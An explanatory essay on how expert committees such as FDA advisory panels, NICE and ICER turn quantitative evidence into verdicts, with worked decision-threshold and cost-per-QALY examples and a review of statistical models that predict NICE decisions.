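# Expert Committees and Quantitative Evidence: From Health Technology Assessment to AI Release Decisions

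## What is a committee judging when it votes on evidence?

Governments and health systems often refer a difficult decision about a technology to a committee of experts. Analysts prepare a quantitative study of the evidence, and the members read it, discuss it and vote. Such committees are common in health technology assessment, which evaluates a drug, device or procedure to help a health system decide whether to pay for it. Drug regulators also use them for advice on whether to allow a product on the market. Companies that build artificial intelligence models make a comparable decision when they choose whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards.

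On 30 July 2026, a panel of outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss RP1, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. Its developer, Replimune, wanted approval to combine it with nivolumab, an existing immunotherapy, for patients whose advanced melanoma had progressed on drugs of nivolumab's type. The FDA had rejected the application in July 2025 and again in April 2026. This time it asked the panel about the IGNYTE trial: "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" (quoted in Replimune, 2026). Ten members voted yes and three voted no.

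The company's trial, IGNYTE, had no control group, and every patient received both RP1 and nivolumab. In its approval announcement a week later, Replimune (2026) said that the trial had enrolled 140 people and that tumours had responded in 24.2% of the 91 included in the efficacy analysis, with responses lasting a median of 14.1 months. According to BioSpace's *Replimune overcomes ‘messy data’ to secure positive adcomm vote for melanoma therapy*, the FDA's Sundeep Agrawal told the panel that the agency found the response results "unreliable and difficult to interpret". He also said that nobody had separated the effect of RP1 from that of nivolumab, and that shrinking tumours do not necessarily mean longer or better lives. In the company's survival data, nearly half of the treated patients were alive at three years, whereas Replimune gives a median survival of less than one year for such patients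 after progression. But people who enrol in a trial may be healthier than those who do not, and Agrawal said that no one can prove a survival gain without a concurrent control group.

The panel members split on the vote, although they all agreed that the trial had significant problems, as Fierce Biotech's *Replimune’s twice-rejected melanoma drug prevails in FDA adcomm* reported. Hussein Tawbi, a melanoma specialist, voted yes because tumours, including some that had not been injected, had shrunk in patients who had no other options. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician, voted no, saying, "There's just so much uncertainty." Lawrence Schwartz, a radiologist, called the data messy but voted yes.

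### Belief, value and action

The FDA's question combines two different judgments. Whether results are "evaluable" is a question of fact and method, because it depends on whether anyone can work out from the trial how often the treatment causes a response. Whether they are "clinically meaningful" depends on how much a response of that size and length is worth to a patient. Neither term refers to approval, but BioSpace reported the vote as support for approving the therapy.

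A panel member's vote therefore depends on what they believe about the facts and how they value the possible outcomes. Tawbi's explanation of his yes vote includes both. He made the factual claim that uninjected tumours shrank, which matters because it suggests the virus sets off an immune response throughout the body. He also said the patients had no other options, which is a reason to value a modest benefit highly.

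Ballman's reason must rest on more than a belief about the evidence, because uncertainty alone doesn't determine a vote. A member who is unsure whether a drug works might still want it on the market if the disease is deadly and the drug is mild, but might reject it if a cheap and effective alternative already exists. To vote no because of uncertainty, a member needs a view on how much certainty the decision requires, which depends on how bad the possible mistakes are.

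### A threshold for approval

Decision theory offers a simple way to write this down. Let p be the probability, in one member's judgement, that a product is safe and effective. Let B be the gain from approving a good product and L the loss from approving a bad one, both measured against rejection, which counts as zero. Approval then has an expected value of

p × B − (1 − p) × L

and the member should vote to approve when this is above zero. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (B + L) > L, or

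p > L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the member's threshold. It depends only on the ratio of L to B, so members don't have to value either one separately. A member who thinks the harm from approving a bad product is nine times the benefit of approving a good one (L = 9B) should approve only if the probability that the product is good is above 0.9. If the member thinks the harm and benefit are equal (L = B), the threshold is 0.5.

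Suppose two members, Ann and Ben, have read the same file and both put the probability at 0.8. Ann thinks L = 9B, so for her approval is worth 0.8B − 0.2 × 9B, or −1.0B, and she votes no. Ben thinks L = B, so for him it is worth 0.8B − 0.2B, or 0.6B, and he votes yes. They have no factual disagreement. More data would lead them to vote the same way only if it moved both their estimates of the probability above 0.9 or below 0.5.

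Two further members, Carla and Dev, make the count harder still to interpret.

| Member | Belief (p) | Valuation | Threshold | Expected value of approval | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80 | L = 9B | 0.9 | −1.0B | No |
| Ben | 0.80 | L = B | 0.5 | +0.6B | Yes |
| Carla | 0.95 | L = 9B | 0.9 | +0.5B | Yes |
| Dev | 0.60 | L = B | 0.5 | +0.2B | Yes |

Ann and Carla share a valuation but vote differently because their beliefs differ. Carla and Dev both vote yes, although they differ in both beliefs and valuations. Ann, the only one to vote no, is more confident in the product than Dev. An outsider who sees only "3 to 1 in favour" might wrongly conclude that three people found the evidence convincing and one did not.

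The rule simplifies a lot, since products are not just good or bad and a regulator can often wait for more evidence instead of refusing forever. Gardner (2026) pointed out in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* that if the FDA had rejected RP1 a third time, the company would have had to wait for a confirmatory trial expected in late 2027. In such a case, B is mainly what patients would gain during the wait, and L the harm they would suffer.

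Even so, the formula is useful for sorting arguments. The absence of other treatments raises B. Agrawal's warning that patients might suffer unnecessary toxicity from a drug they did not need is a reason to set L higher. The type of approval also matters, because a mistake that the agency can reverse does less harm than a permanent one. On 6 August the FDA granted RP1 accelerated approval, which it may withdraw if later trials fail to confirm the benefit. In announcing the decision, the FDA (2026) cited the response figures, which bear on p, and the urgent need that clinicians and patient advocates had described, which bears on B.

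### Splits over values

Two other FDA panels from 2026 show how much a vote can depend on something besides the facts. In April, advisers voted 6 to 3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. In the company's trial, patients were switched to the new drug as soon as testing detected a particular tumour mutation, before any scan showed the cancer growing.

In *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, McKenzie interviews Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who attended the meeting without a vote. Singh said committee members kept returning to the missing survival benefit, although the trial was too small to settle whether the drug extended life. She would have voted yes because she considered a longer time without progression worthwhile in itself. Part of that disagreement is factual, since a delay in progression may or may not predict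 longer survival. The rest is about how much a delay is worth to a patient who does not live longer because of it.

A panel on peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote, divided more openly in July. It voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to advise the FDA to let pharmacies produce several of them, although the agency's scientists had found little evidence that they were safe or effective. Boston 25 News' *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr* reported that David Pope, a pharmacist, voted yes so that patients could decide with their doctors and pharmacists. Pope's reason falls outside the formula because it concerns who should weigh p, B and L, not their values. Elizabeth Rebello, a physician at a cancer centre, objected that the panel was responding to market demand instead of "solid science". The two were answering different questions,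 and a trial result might not have changed Pope's vote.

### Assessment, appraisal and deliberation

Health technology assessment distinguishes assessment, in which analysts assemble and model the evidence, from appraisal, in which a committee judges it. Richardson, Mittmann and Kaunelis also call appraisal "contextualization" and say it typically involves an expert review committee. At the RP1 meeting, the FDA staff's review served as the assessment, and the panel did the appraisal.

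Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among the people who will decide, in which they may change their minds. A joint task force of two international professional societies, HTAi and ISPOR, found no widely recognised definition of a deliberative process, so it wrote its own. Under its definition, people who deliberate use good information to examine a question critically, and weigh the evidence and the reasons on each side, to guide a later decision (ISPOR, 2022). The task force's report, *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* (Oortwijn, Husereau and colleagues, 2022), recommends deliberation especially where people are likely to disagree about which facts are relevant, how to interpret them, or which values should count. In the formula, discussion can change both p and the ratio of L to B. A member who switches sides after a discussion may have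 learned something about the trial, or may have come to see the patients' situation differently.

Consultation is a more limited role, which Oortwijn and colleagues describe as providing information for a deliberation that others conduct. The members of the public who spoke at the RP1 meeting had this role, and all of them supported approval. Diane Aronson, the patient representative, sat on the panel and voted no. "Hope is important, but reality weighed into my vote," she explained.

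Aggregation means combining separate judgements by a rule such as a mean, a median or a majority vote. It doesn't require discussion, so thirteen experts could have sent in their answers on RP1 without meeting. Health economists also use the word for adding up benefits across a population, or for merging several kinds of benefit into one score. *Approaches to Aggregation and Decision Making* (Phelps, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2018) discusses both of these uses. It describes deliberative bodies as groups that start from quantitative information and finish with a vote, so aggregation comes at the end of deliberation. If such a group judges well, the reason could be the quantitative information, the discussion or the way the votes were combined.

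Committees also differ in whether their conclusions are binding and how they reach them. An advisory committee, such as an FDA panel, sends its view to someone else, who makes the decision and may disagree. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the agency departed from its panels in 3 of 7 cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. An adviser can therefore report on the strength of the evidence and leave the choice of action to the agency, while a member of a binding committee has to choose. Oortwijn and colleagues report that committees on drug coverage use consensus in the Netherlands, majority voting in France and Scotland, and a mixture in Australia, Brazil and England. A vote leaves a public count of the dissenters, whereas outsiders learn how many members had doubts about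 a consensus only if the committee tells them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A committee can make a wrong approval, by recommending a bad product, or a wrong rejection, by turning away a good one. Raising the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 keeps out more bad products but also more good ones. Only better evidence or better judgement can reduce both errors at once.

Wrong approvals tend to come to light because doctors prescribe the product, patients report harms, and under accelerated approval a confirmatory trial may show no benefit. A rejection leaves much less to observe. Few people outside trials receive the product, so nobody can point to the patients it would have helped, and the company may give up before anyone finds out. Replimune cut 60% of its workforce after its melanoma treatment, RP1, was rejected for the second time in April 2026. *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to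 Win Approval in Melanoma* (Doherty, 2026) counts three applications over more than 19 months. RP1 had a phase 3 trial under way, which might eventually have exposed a wrong rejection if the company could keep paying for it.

Wrong approvals are easier to see than wrong rejections, which distorts any attempt to score a committee. Suppose 60 of 100 products are good. A moderate committee approves 50 products, 45 good and 5 bad. A strict committee approves 20, 19 good and 1 bad. Anyone who checks only the approved products will find an error rate of 10% for the moderate committee and 5% for the strict one, and will prefer the strict one. But the moderate committee also rejected 15 good products, for a total of 20 errors, and the strict committee rejected 41, for a total of 42.

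Even the full count of errors is a test of accuracy only if the two kinds of error matter equally. If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the moderate committee's errors add up to 5 × 9 + 15 = 60 units of harm and the strict committee's to 1 × 9 + 41 = 50, so the strict committee does better despite making more errors. Which committee performed better therefore depends on the ratio of L to B, which follow-up data cannot provide.

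### What accuracy can test

Accuracy is a fair test of beliefs. If members write down the probability that each product will work before the outcome is known, someone can later compare those probabilities with what happened. About eight in ten of the products to which a member gave 0.8 should turn out to work. A yes or no vote records much less about what a member believed. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a product will probably work, but Ann votes no and Ben votes yes. If the product proves effective, Ann's vote will look like a mistake and Ben's will look right, even though they held the same belief.

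Anyone who judges the RP1 vote by the phase 3 results could make the same mistake. If the trial fails, the three dissenters will seem to have been the better judges, but the published count and a few quoted remarks are not enough to tell whether they were. A member could have given RP1 a 60% chance, voted yes because the patients had so little to lose, and been well calibrated.

Valuations need a different kind of scrutiny from predictions. Evidence can inform them, since researchers can survey patients on how they rate a year of life with a given side effect. But no later trial can prove how heavily a regulator should weigh those ratings against the risk that the drug is useless. It is reasonable to ask whose values the committee applied, whether it applied them consistently, and whether the people affected have grounds to accept the procedure. A committee could do very well by these standards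 and still predict poorly, or the reverse.

Most guidance for health committees is about procedure. Oortwijn and colleagues suggest indicators for evaluating a deliberative process, including transparency, impartiality, consistency, public trust and acceptance of the decisions. They do not present the list as complete, and they acknowledge that a body might also look at whether health improved overall. But none of the indicators they list measures whether the members' factual judgements turned out to be correct.

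## How does a health technology committee get from a model to a verdict?

The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) in England relies on the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to judge whether new medicines are worth their price. NICE gives each medicine to one of its independent committees, whose members include doctors, statisticians, health economists and lay people. A committee's verdict has more force than an FDA panel's vote, because the NHS normally has to make a recommended medicine available within three months.

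NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, or around 70 a year. Many companies secure a recommendation by lowering their price during the appraisal, so the procedure is partly a negotiation.

### What the committee receives

An appraisal starts with a scope, a short document in which NICE sets out which patients the appraisal covers, which existing treatment serves as the comparison and which outcomes count. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because a drug that looks impressive beside no treatment can be poor value beside a cheap generic that works almost as well.

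The company that makes the drug then submits its trial evidence and an economic model, a computer simulation of what happens to patients and costs under the new treatment and under existing care. The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in poorer health.

Take an imaginary cancer drug. Patients on existing care live for 2 years on average, in a state of health that the public rates at 0.6, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. That comes to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 QALYs. Patients on the new drug live for 2.5 years at a rating of 0.68, or 1.7 QALYs. Existing care costs £9,000 per patient, and care with the new drug costs £23,000. The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

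(£23,000 − £9,000) / (1.7 − 1.2) = £14,000 / 0.5 = £28,000 per QALY.

Real models also discount costs and benefits that lie in the future, but the ratio works in the same way.

The ratings of 0.6 and 0.68 are value judgements that members of the public made long before the committee met. In slides, NICE (2025) described plans to replace the current ratings, which date from the 1990s, with a set based on how good or bad 1,200 people judged different states of health to be. If the new ratings for the two states in the example were 0.65 and 0.70, the gain would shrink to 0.45 QALY and the ratio would rise to about £31,000, even with the same trial results.

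Many patients may still be alive when a trial ends, so the company also has to assume how long its drug keeps working. An independent academic group, contracted to review the submission, checks the evidence and the model, questions the company, and reruns the model with assumptions it finds more plausible. Suppose the company assumed that the imaginary drug protects patients for life, but the academics think the effect fades after treatment stops. Their version of the model gives a gain of 0.35 QALY and a ratio of £40,000. Neither side has made an arithmetical mistake, and the trial was too short to show which assumption is right.

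### What displaced care means

Since April 2026, NICE has compared such ratios with a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A limit makes sense because money the NHS spends on one treatment can't fund care elsewhere, and NICE tells its committees to consider this opportunity cost. Usually nobody can identify the patients who lose out. A hospital may leave a nursing post vacant for longer, or a waiting list may grow.

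Economists put the gain and the loss on one scale by calculating the net health benefit:

net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost / threshold).

The last term is the health that the money would have produced elsewhere, assuming the NHS gains one QALY each time it spends the threshold amount. At a threshold of £25,000, the £14,000 spent per patient on the imaginary drug would have bought 0.56 QALY for other patients. The drug gives each treated patient 0.5 QALY, so the population loses 0.06 QALY per patient treated, or 60 QALYs per 1,000. At £35,000, the same money would have bought only 0.40 QALY elsewhere, so the population gains 0.10 QALY per patient treated, or 100 QALYs per 1,000.

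The sign changes because the two calculations make different assumptions about the rest of the NHS. Net health benefit predicts health gained and lost only if the threshold is an estimate of what the NHS has to spend to produce one more QALY. If the threshold is a policy about how much to pay for new medicines, the health actually displaced could be quite different. Suppose the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. The £14,000 then displaces 0.93 QALY, and the population loses a net 0.43 QALY per patient if the treatment is approved, whatever the official threshold.

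Estimates of this quantity vary widely. The *Value Assessment Framework* (2023), the methods document of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private US body, cites two US estimates. The economist Karl Claxton estimated roughly $30,000 to $40,000 per QALY, and David Vanness estimated $104,000 for private insurance plans. ICER conceded that there was a case for lowering its price range to $50,000–$100,000. It kept $100,000–$150,000 partly for consistency and partly as an incentive for innovation, neither of which is evidence about displaced care.

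### How sure the model is

A single ratio doesn't show how uncertain the result is. In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, analysts replace each uncertain input, such as the drug's effect on survival, with a probability distribution. The computer draws a value for every input, calculates the costs and QALYs, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts then count the share of runs in which the treatment is cost-effective at a given threshold. Plotting that share across many thresholds produces a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

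For the imaginary drug, suppose that the extra cost is certain and that uncertainty about the QALY gain follows a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. At a threshold of £25,000, the drug must produce at least 0.56 QALY to be worth its cost, and it does so in about a third of the runs.

| Threshold per QALY | QALYs displaced by £14,000 | Net health benefit | Share of runs in which the drug is cost-effective |
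|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 9% |
| £25,000 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 34% |
| £30,000 | 0.47 | +0.03 | 59% |
| £35,000 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 75% |

A committee that wanted only to maximise expected health would use only the third column. At £35,000 it would recommend the drug, despite a one-in-four chance that the drug reduces the population's overall health. The fourth column matters if the committee can wait for better data, or if it would struggle to withdraw a drug that patients already take. For some medicines, NICE committees can instead recommend funding for a limited period while the company collects more evidence.

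The percentages cover only the uncertainty that the analysts put into the model. If the company's model assumes a lifelong effect, every run uses that assumption, so the 75% figure applies only if the effect lasts for life. The calculation therefore leaves out the academic group's objection. Analysts can show the objection's consequences in a separate scenario, but someone still has to judge how likely that scenario is.

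The agencies are still working out how best to show all this to a committee. An advisory group convened by the heads of NICE, the US institute and Canada's Drug Agency released a draft report on how to evaluate and communicate uncertainty in economic models (Ranade, 2026, *ICER Weekly View*). Public comments closed on 2 November 2026.

### Extra weight for severe illness

A QALY normally counts the same whoever receives it, but NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions. Analysts calculate how many QALYs patients lose to the condition under existing care (the absolute shortfall) and what share this is of the QALYs they could expect without it (the proportional shortfall). NICE multiplies the treatment's QALY gain by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85%, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

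Patients in the example can expect 1.2 QALYs on existing care. Older patients who could expect 6 without the disease lose 4.8, or 80%, and the drug gets no extra weight. Younger patients who could expect 14 lose 12.8, or 91%. For them, the drug's gain of 0.5 QALYs counts as 0.6, and the ratio drops from £28,000 to about £23,300 per QALY, below the bottom of the standard range. With the highest weight, it would be about £16,500.

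The multiplier reflects a judgment about fairness, which NICE made in advance so that each committee would not have to make its own. However, it gives extra weight only to the drug's patients, and not to the unknown patients who lose care elsewhere, even though some of them may be just as ill.

NICE can also support higher prices in other ways. It says that a different method of valuing future costs and benefits lets the NHS pay about 10% more on average for treatments that can cure. Committees may also accept a higher price where a disease involves serious health inequalities, as they did for a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases go through a separate programme, where the cost-effectiveness threshold ranges from £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

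### The meeting

In the public part of the meeting, committee members question the company, the academic group, doctors who treat the disease, and patients or carers. They then continue in private, because the price the NHS would actually pay is often confidential, and reach a decision.

To reach a verdict, committee members settle on two numbers. They choose the assumptions they find most plausible, which gives them a preferred ratio, and they choose the highest ratio they would accept for this medicine. For the imaginary drug, members might think that the effect fades more slowly than the academics believe and settle on a gain of 0.4 QALY, which gives a ratio of £35,000. If the highest ratio they would accept is £30,000, they would not recommend the drug at its current price.

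The company can also use those two numbers to work out the discount it needs to get a yes. With a gain of 0.4 QALY, the extra cost per patient can't exceed 0.4 × £30,000 = £12,000, so the company has to take £2,000 off. If the committee accepted only £25,000 per QALY, the discount would have to be £4,000. Members choose this limit by judgement, and changing it by a few thousand pounds can be worth millions to a company.

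The preferred ratio depends mainly on what members believe about the drug, and the acceptable ratio on what they think a QALY is worth in these circumstances. But committees also tend to lower the acceptable ratio when the evidence is weak, so doubts about the facts affect both numbers. If a committee distrusts a trial and therefore both picks pessimistic assumptions and lowers the acceptable ratio, it counts the same doubt twice.

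Outsiders find it hard to check for this. A report hosted by the ABPI (2025), the British drug industry's trade association, found that the reasons for decisions within the range are "often unclear", particularly how much each special consideration moved the acceptable ratio. The companies the ABPI represents stand to gain from a higher ratio, but the complaint is reasonable. If the published guidance gives £30,000 and lists three considerations, a reader can't tell which of them mattered. Researchers have tried to use statistics to estimate the weight of each consideration from NICE's past decisions.

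### From draft to final guidance

If the committee intends to reject a technology, or to recommend it only for some patients, NICE normally publishes draft guidance and asks for comments. The company can respond with new analyses or a lower price, and patient groups and doctors can point out what the committee misunderstood. The committee then meets again. NICE usually skips this consultation when the committee's answer is a clear yes.

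NICE then issues final draft guidance, which the company and other participants can appeal against. They must show that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. A panel hears the appeal and can send the matter back to the committee, but it can't substitute its own verdict. Once any appeals are over, NICE publishes the final guidance.

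An appeal is therefore mostly a test of procedure. A company that thinks the committee was too pessimistic about its drug has little to appeal on, provided the committee's view was reasonable. If later data prove the company right, it can ask for a new appraisal. NICE says it will consider one if, for instance, significant new evidence is likely to change the recommendation materially. But it does not routinely re-evaluate its negative decisions, and nobody systematically finds out which of them were mistakes.

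### Ministers take over the threshold

For more than two decades, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. On 1 December 2025 the government announced that it would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The increase was part of a trade deal with the United States and the first formal one since NICE was founded in 1999, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported. The change took effect in April 2026 and covers standard appraisals, including those already under way. The range for ultra-rare diseases stayed the same.

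When the government announced the change, NICE (2025) expected it to add three to five medicines, or new uses of medicines, a year. That is a small increase on around 70 recommendations a year. The effect on spending could be larger, because a higher threshold also raises what a company can charge for a drug that NICE would have approved anyway. If a drug adds 0.5 QALY, the most the NHS would pay for it over existing care rises from £15,000 to £17,500 at the top of the range. The Pharmaceutical Journal wrote that the NHS could spend 25% more on new medicines.

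NICE had no power to make the change on a minister's instruction, so the government proposed to amend the regulations. Ministers would be able to direct NICE on its threshold, and NICE would no longer have to consult the public on the resulting changes to its methods. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 respondents' views on the proposal. Removing the duty to consult was the least popular part, with 76% against it. Respondents wrote that the public should have a say, and some worried about NICE's reputation and democratic accountability.

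The answers to another question are harder to interpret, because people who wanted ministers to have less power gave the same answer as people who wanted them to have more. The department asked whether the new power should be limited to the standard threshold, and 57% disagreed. Many of them wrote that they objected to ministers having any such power. But 62% of the businesses also disagreed, and some respondents wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, such as the rate at which it discounts future benefits. Of those who explained their answer, 40% raised political interference. Others feared that a higher threshold would take money from the rest of the NHS and leave the population less healthy overall.

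The government went ahead in March 2026. It argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" for elected ministers to decide, since it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. NICE would remain in charge of its other methods. On consultation, the Department of Health and Social Care replied that NICE could not meaningfully consult on the substance of a decision that belonged to ministers. NICE could still consult on how to carry out the decision, and had done so that January.

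This reply is convincing on spending, because how much a country spends on medicines is a political choice that a committee of experts has no special claim to make. It is weaker on displaced care, because a minister's direction doesn't change what the NHS could achieve with the same money elsewhere. NICE said that committees would still consider opportunity cost, "albeit at a higher value". Unless the NHS has become less productive or has received extra money to cover the difference, the higher value does not reflect what patients elsewhere will lose. In the example, the imaginary drug's net loss at £25,000 then becomes a net gain at £35,000 only in the calculation.

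### A £5,000 rise without a meeting

The change complicated the appraisal of medicines that a committee had already discussed under the old range but for which NICE had not yet issued final draft guidance. If a medicine was cost-effective under the old range, its guidance went ahead. If it was not, and the company indicated that the new range could change the result, NICE would pause the appraisal. Once the new range was in force, NICE would add £5,000 to the highest ratio that the committee had accepted, without further committee discussion. If a medicine would not be cost-effective even with this increase, NICE issued its negative guidance without delay.

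Suppose that in February 2026 a committee accepted the company's figure of £28,000 for the imaginary drug but set its limit at £25,000, so it rejected the drug. In April the limit rose to £30,000 and the verdict changed to yes, without any new evidence about the drug or another committee meeting. If the original limit had been £20,000, it would have risen to £25,000 and the drug would still have failed.

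NICE could do this because its committees record an acceptable ratio separately from their assessment of the drug. If they had recorded only a yes or a no, officials would have had to ask every committee what it would have decided under a different threshold. The rule also has a weakness, because some committees set a low ratio out of doubt about the evidence. A flat increase keeps the reduction for that doubt at the same number of pounds per QALY, and NICE did not ask the committees whether they would have agreed to that.

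### Public votes at the US institute

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) publishes evidence reports and holds public meetings at which independent panels vote on them. It has no power over what American insurers cover, but insurers and companies may use the results when they negotiate prices. Its three panels consist of practising clinicians, researchers and experts in patient advocacy, all subject to strict rules on conflicts of interest.

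ICER's (2020) guide to its methods describes the order of a meeting. Panel members receive the report about two weeks beforehand. On the day, ICER's staff and consultants present the clinical evidence and the economic model, and then companies, patients and other members of the public speak for a few minutes each. The panel votes next, with patients and clinical experts available to answer questions. Finally, a round table that includes insurers and companies discusses what to do about the findings.

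ICER's panels vote separately on matters that a NICE committee combines in one recommendation. Under the current framework, in effect since 2023 and last revised in July 2026, they start with the clinical evidence. Members vote yes or no on whether it is "adequate to demonstrate" that one treatment has a greater net health benefit than another for a given group of patients. According to ICER, a no means that the existing evidence is insufficient to show an advantage, so it isn't a finding that the treatment fails.

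The panel then votes on considerations the model may not capture, such as whether patients still have a substantial unmet need and whether the treatment would make life much easier for carers. Other questions concern groups the health system has not served fairly. Members answer on a three-point scale. For a benefit beyond health, the options are no improvement, a small improvement or a substantial improvement. For an ethical priority such as unmet need, the options are typical obligations, some added obligations or substantial added obligations. Until July 2026, members used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

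The panel takes severity into account in these votes. Members see the same kinds of shortfall that NICE uses, but the institute doesn't weight QALYs by severity because it considers the research too immature for a formal weight. It also tried a scoring system in which members assign a weight to every criterion, but found it too complicated to use reliably.

In the last vote, members weigh everything together and rate the treatment's long-term value for money at its current or assumed price as high, intermediate or low. This question mixes facts and values, much as "clinically meaningful" did at the RP1 meeting, but the earlier votes make the two easier to separate. If a panel finds the clinical evidence adequate and still rates the value as low, the price is the likely reason.

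An October 2026 meeting on two new drugs for high blood pressure, reported in ICER's *Institute for Clinical and Economic Review Publishes Final Evidence Report on Treatments* (2026), shows the whole sequence. The panel voted 14 to 0 that the evidence was inadequate to show that AstraZeneca's baxdrostat had a net health benefit over existing drugs such as spironolactone. It recognised substantial added obligations, since uncontrolled high blood pressure disproportionately affects a racial or ethnic group that the health system has not served equitably, but still rated baxdrostat's value as low, again by 14 to 0. The company charges $10,950 a year, and ICER's fair price was $1,600 to $2,400.

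### When a panel doesn't need to vote

Under the institute's 2017–2019 framework, panels voted on a treatment's value only when its ratio was between $50,000 and $175,000 per QALY. Treatments below that range automatically counted as high value, and those above it as low value. Pharmaceutical Technology reviewed the institute's decisions and observed that the ratio often determined the rating without a vote.

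The institute deliberately set a wider range for voting than for prices. BioCentury's *ICER updates value assessment framework* (2017) reported that it kept $100,000–$150,000 per QALY for judging prices, while its panels would vote across the broader range. A panel could therefore call a treatment poor value even if its ratio met the usual standard, or reasonable value even if it did not.

The rule leaves members more time for close cases, since few would find enough unmeasured benefit in a drug costing $600,000 per QALY to call it good value. It also stops a panel from endorsing an extremely expensive drug after moving testimony. The institute's two benchmark prices for baxdrostat imply that each extra $800 a year in price adds about $50,000 to the cost per QALY, which puts the drug at well over $600,000 per QALY at its list price. The old rule would probably have applied and produced the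 same verdict that the panel reached unanimously.

The rule was harder to defend near the $175,000 cutoff. A treatment at $174,000 could win an intermediate rating from a sympathetic panel, while one at $176,000 was rated low value before any discussion, even though a $2,000 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in most models. The rule also implied that nothing outside the model could outweigh a ratio above $175,000, which is a strong claim about, say, the first treatment for a fatal childhood disease.

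The institute has since dropped it. Panels now vote on value whatever the cost-effectiveness ratio, and the current framework makes this explicit for ultra-rare disease treatments, even if they cost more than $200,000 per QALY.

### Agreement or a count

NICE committees try to reach consensus and vote only if they can't. Their published guidance explains at length which assumptions the members preferred, whereas the US institute's vote counts show little about why each member voted as they did.

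Committees in some countries decide by consensus and others by vote, and this choice can also change the verdict. Suppose seven members would fund a drug for all patients and six would fund it only for the most severely ill. Under majority voting, the committee would recommend it for all patients. A committee that needs consensus has to keep talking, and it may recommend the drug only for the most severely ill because all thirteen members can accept that. The six then have more influence than they would in a vote, and the published recommendation will look unanimous.

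## How far do the numbers settle the verdict, and could a formula do the rest?

NICE committees work from an economic model and a published range of acceptable cost-effectiveness ratios, so an outsider with the same documents should be able to predict many of their verdicts. Researchers have tried to do this with statistics. If one number predicted every verdict, it would be fair to ask what the committee adds.

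### Predicting verdicts from the ratio

*The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2013) analysed all 229 appraisals that NICE completed up to the end of 2011. Thirteen drug companies paid for the work. NICE often recommends a treatment for only some patients, so the researchers split the appraisals into 763 decisions, each recommending or rejecting one technology for one group of patients.

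For about 428 of these decisions they had a usable cost-effectiveness ratio for a treatment that was both better and more expensive than existing care. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It converts the ratio into a probability of a yes, which falls along an S-shaped curve as the ratio rises. With the ratio as the only input, their results correspond roughly to

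log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.067 × (44 − R)

where p is the probability that NICE recommends the treatment and R is the ratio in thousands of pounds per QALY. At £44,000 the right-hand side is zero and p is 0.5. The imaginary cancer drug from the earlier examples had a ratio of £28,000 on the company's assumptions, which gives it about a three-in-four chance of a yes. On the academic group's assumptions its ratio was £40,000, and the chance drops to 57%.

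Dakin and colleagues counted any probability of at least 0.5 as a predicted yes. Predictions from the ratio alone matched 82% of the decisions, only 15 percentage points better than always predicting yes, which would have been right 67% of the time because NICE said yes in 287 of the 428 cases. They correctly identified 93% of the recommendations but only 59% of the rejections.

The counts for each part of the scale show where the ratio is informative:

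| Ratio per QALY | Decisions | Recommended | Share recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £20,000 | 182 | 167 | 92% |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | 61 | 50 | 82% |
| Above £30,000 | 184 | 70 | 38% |

A rule that recommended every treatment with a ratio up to £30,000, the top of NICE's range at the time, and rejected the rest would have matched 78% of these decisions. Most of its errors would have been rejections of the 70 treatments that NICE recommended with ratios above that limit.

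NICE became more likely to reject a treatment than to recommend it at somewhere between £39,000 and £44,000, depending on which other factors the researchers included. If committees recommended some expensive treatments for reasons that nobody could measure, this range overstates NICE's real limit for an ordinary treatment. It also averages over very different diseases. In the most detailed version of the model, the tipping point was about £20,000 for respiratory disease, £46,000 for cancer and £56,000 for musculoskeletal disease.

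Apart from the ratio, the researchers singled out only the type of disease as having a significant effect. They couldn't tell whether committees favoured certain diseases or the treatments differed in some other way. The finding was also fragile, because the effects of cancer and musculoskeletal disease were no longer significant in a simpler model with only the ratio and three disease groups.

A model using every factor except the ratio matched 73% of decisions, six percentage points more than always guessing yes. A model with 30 terms matched 87%. But the researchers had too few appraisals to set some aside for testing, so they checked each model on the same decisions they had used to build it. This makes any model look more accurate than it would be on new decisions, especially one with 30 terms.

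NICE made 161 of the 763 decisions (21%) without considering cost-effectiveness, either on clinical grounds or because clinical evidence was lacking.

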